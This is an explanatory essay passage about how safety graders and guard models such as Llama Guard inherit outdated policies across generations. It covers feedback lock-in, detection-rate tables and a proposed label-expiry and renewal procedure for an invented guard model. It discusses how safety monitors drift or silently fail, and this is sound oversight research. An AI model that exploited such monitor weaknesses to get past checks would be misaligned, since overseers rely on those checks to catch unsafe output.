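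The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. If that is right, the effect may be easy to avoid. The finding is mostly an analogy for graders, because an old grader's labels openly reflect its policy and a new grader can learn it directly from them. But it suggests caution about training on conversations written by an older model, since deleting every visible trace of the old policy might not remove its influence.

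Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied feedback between chatbots and their users. In their mathematical model, many people and one AI system estimate the same unknown quantity. The AI system learns from people's beliefs, and people then treat its answer as independent evidence, so they count their own opinions twice. The group can settle on a false answer when

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

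N is the number of participants, including the AI system. λ₁ is the weight the system gives each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives the system's, where 1 means as much as their own. With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, which is enough. The group reached a false answer in all 15 simulations with a product of 1.1, but moved towards the true one when the product was 0.9.

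The researchers also had 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano play people who consulted a supposed expert on four controversial topics. The expert only summarised the group's views, yet those views converged and the group grew more confident in them. In records of real chatbot use, the variety of ideas in users' messages fell after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower, although in some cases it rose over time. Those records are consistent with a feedback loop, but other changes around the time of a release could have contributed.

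The study concerns users' beliefs, so it can't show that graders lock in a safety policy. But the mistake of double counting applies to graders too. If a new grader learned from an old one's labels, their agreement gives a developer little more evidence than the old grader's verdict alone.

### How long an old rule could last

As an illustration, suppose an old grader gives every reply that changes the subject a 100% probability of being unsafe, while a new policy allows all such replies. For each new generation, the developer takes two-thirds of the labels on these replies from the previous grader and one-third from annotators who follow the new policy. The new grader learns the average of these labels.

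If the old grader passes on its probabilities, each generation closes a third of the remaining gap. The share left after n generations is

(1 − 1/3)ⁿ = (2/3)ⁿ

After three generations this is 8/27, or about 30%. The result is very different if each grader passes on only a verdict, with a cutoff of 50%.

| Grader | Probability of "unsafe" if graders pass on probabilities | Probability of "unsafe" if graders pass on verdicts |
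|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 100% | 100% |
| First successor | 67% | 67% |
| Second successor | 44% | 67% |
| Third successor | 30% | 67% |

In the last column, the first successor still calls every change of subject unsafe, because 67% is above the cutoff. It passes that verdict on to the next grader, which also ends up at 67%. The gap in verdicts never narrows, although a third of the labels are new each time. If just over half the labels had been new, the verdicts would have changed in one generation.

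Real graders treat some changes of subject differently from others, so the shift would be less tidy. But a developer who changes a rule should replace the old labels that depend on it, because adding some new labels alongside them may have no visible effect.

### Continuity by choice

Keeping an old policy means scores stay comparable from year to year, and users don't find that a reply acceptable last month is now blocked. It also guards against a careless rewrite of a rule that took experts months to get right. da Cruz Filho and colleagues deliberately based their categories on a public standard, partly to let others compare and cite the verdicts, a reason they stated. By contrast, their Qwen student inherited its habit of naming one category by accident, though they noticed and reported it.

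Developers also revise their policies, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec. Guard models change too, as *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found in tests of 19 of them. The researchers extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents and had language models write examples that broke or followed each rule. The table shows the share of unsafe examples that successive versions of Llama Guard flagged.

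| Version | Social media messages | Finance | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 22.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 36.3% | 82.8% | 53.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 49.4% | 49.0% | 38.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 54.8% | 60.6% | 3.8% |

The average F1 score on rules for Instagram rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for the fourth. The score for hate speech peaked at 0.777 in the third version and fell to 0.734 in the fourth. These figures make it unlikely that the policy stayed the same across the whole series. But they don't show that Meta intended each change, because the base models and training data changed too. The collapse in performance on EU AI Act cases looks more like an accident than a decision to permit what the law forbids.

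Reusing data or a base model doesn't necessarily keep a grader from changing either. According to Rao and colleagues, the training set for Llama Guard 2 started from its predecessor's and added versions of hard examples with reversed labels. NVIDIA built its Aegis guard models by training the first Llama Guard on new human labels. On the social media messages, the stricter Aegis model flagged 70.6% of unsafe examples and the more permissive one 48.6%, compared with 22.9% for the first Llama Guard.

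The base model may matter even less when labels are plentiful. Rao and colleagues trained six different base models on WildGuardMix, and their F1 scores for harmful responses on WildGuardTest ranged only from 75.0% to 78.7%. But models with similar average scores can still give different verdicts on rare cases, and Christian's team found in its study of reward models that some values from the base model persist through a great deal of training.

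Researchers have observed graders inheriting labels, categories and habits, and judges that barely respond to a changed policy, as in the experiment by Alloula's team. But none of these studies followed a rule through several generations of graders after its developer had changed it. Lock-in of a safety policy is therefore an inference from these findings, and how common it is remains unknown.

### A renewal procedure

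Suppose the developer of Lantern 2, the invented guard model, reverses its rule on changing the subject. Under version 2.0 of the guidelines, a reply that changes the subject is a violation unless the chatbot first makes clear that it doesn't share the user's view. The developer plans to train Lantern 3 in March 2027 and has to decide what to carry over.

Every label should expire after a set period, perhaps a year, or as soon as anyone changes the guideline sentence it was based on. The developer keeps expired labels in storage, but the training program skips them until someone renews them. A year is arbitrary, and labels based on a rule about slang may need a shorter period than those based on a rule about poisons. Labels that Lantern 2 produced need expiry dates too, along with a record of which version of the policy it had learned.

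To decide whether to renew the other labels, the developer has annotators relabel a sample without seeing the old verdicts. A random sample can miss problems with rare cases. Changes of subject made up 4.6% of Lantern 2's first 9,000 conversations, so a random sample of 300 would contain about 14. If a tenth of the labels on some equally rare kind of reply were out of date, there would be a 23% chance that none of the 14 sampled labels was out of date (0.9¹⁴). With 60 examples for each rule, that chance would fall to about 0.2%.

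Half of these annotators should follow the old guidelines and half the new ones. If labels under the old guidelines have also shifted, the cause may be a different pool of annotators or a change in how people read the same words. Some differences will be due to chance, so the developer also needs to know how often two fresh groups disagree under the same guidelines.

Each changed rule then needs its own test, with some cases that should get a new verdict and others that should keep their old one. The developer sets the pass mark before training. Unchanged rules also need tests, because a new version could lose an ability without anyone noticing, as Llama Guard 4 seems to have done with the EU AI Act.

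The old benchmark remains useful if the developer splits it in two. Where both policies require the same verdict, scores are still comparable with those of earlier graders. The developer relabels the examples where the verdicts differ and reports those results separately.

A named person should approve everything that Lantern 3 inherits. This should be someone responsible for the policy, because an engineer with a release deadline has a reason to keep whatever already exists. Anything that nobody approves stays out. The approval might look like this:

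| Possible inheritance | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on changes of subject | Replace all | Version 2.0 reverses the rule |
| Other labels | Renew for a year | The fresh sample differed from them no more than two fresh groups differed from each other |
| Lantern 2 as a labelling model | Use only to find examples for annotators | It learned the old rule |
| Harm categories | Keep, and add "lets a hateful remark pass" | The old list has no place for the new violation |
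| Base model | Replace with a newer version | Better in other languages, but every rule needs retesting |
| Benchmark | Keep in two parts | Preserves comparison without rewarding the old rule |

A developer who corrects a label should keep the old one alongside the new one. da Cruz Filho and colleagues did this when they corrected for two weaknesses they had found in Llama Guard 3. For example, the model often missed personal information, so their training program added that category to 1,711 examples as it loaded them, leaving Llama Guard 3's stored labels unchanged. This let the team switch the corrections off and measure their effect, which was within the range of chance for the overall scores.

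A small developer could save money and spare annotators by limiting fresh labelling to changed rules and a few high-risk ones, and giving the rest a later expiry date.

The developer should also decide in advance when to retire a grader. It could reasonably do so if the grader still fails the test on a changed rule after retraining, if more than a set share of its labels have expired, or if nobody can establish which policy its labels followed. If Lantern 2 fails only on changes of subject and no replacement is ready, people could review those replies while it keeps grading the rest.

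Retirement has to cover every use of the grader. A developer could remove Lantern 2 from its chatbot and still use it to filter training data, choose between replies or label examples for Lantern 3. Even after these uses stop, the grader's old verdicts will remain in any dataset it helped label, so the developer needs to be able to find them and let them expire.
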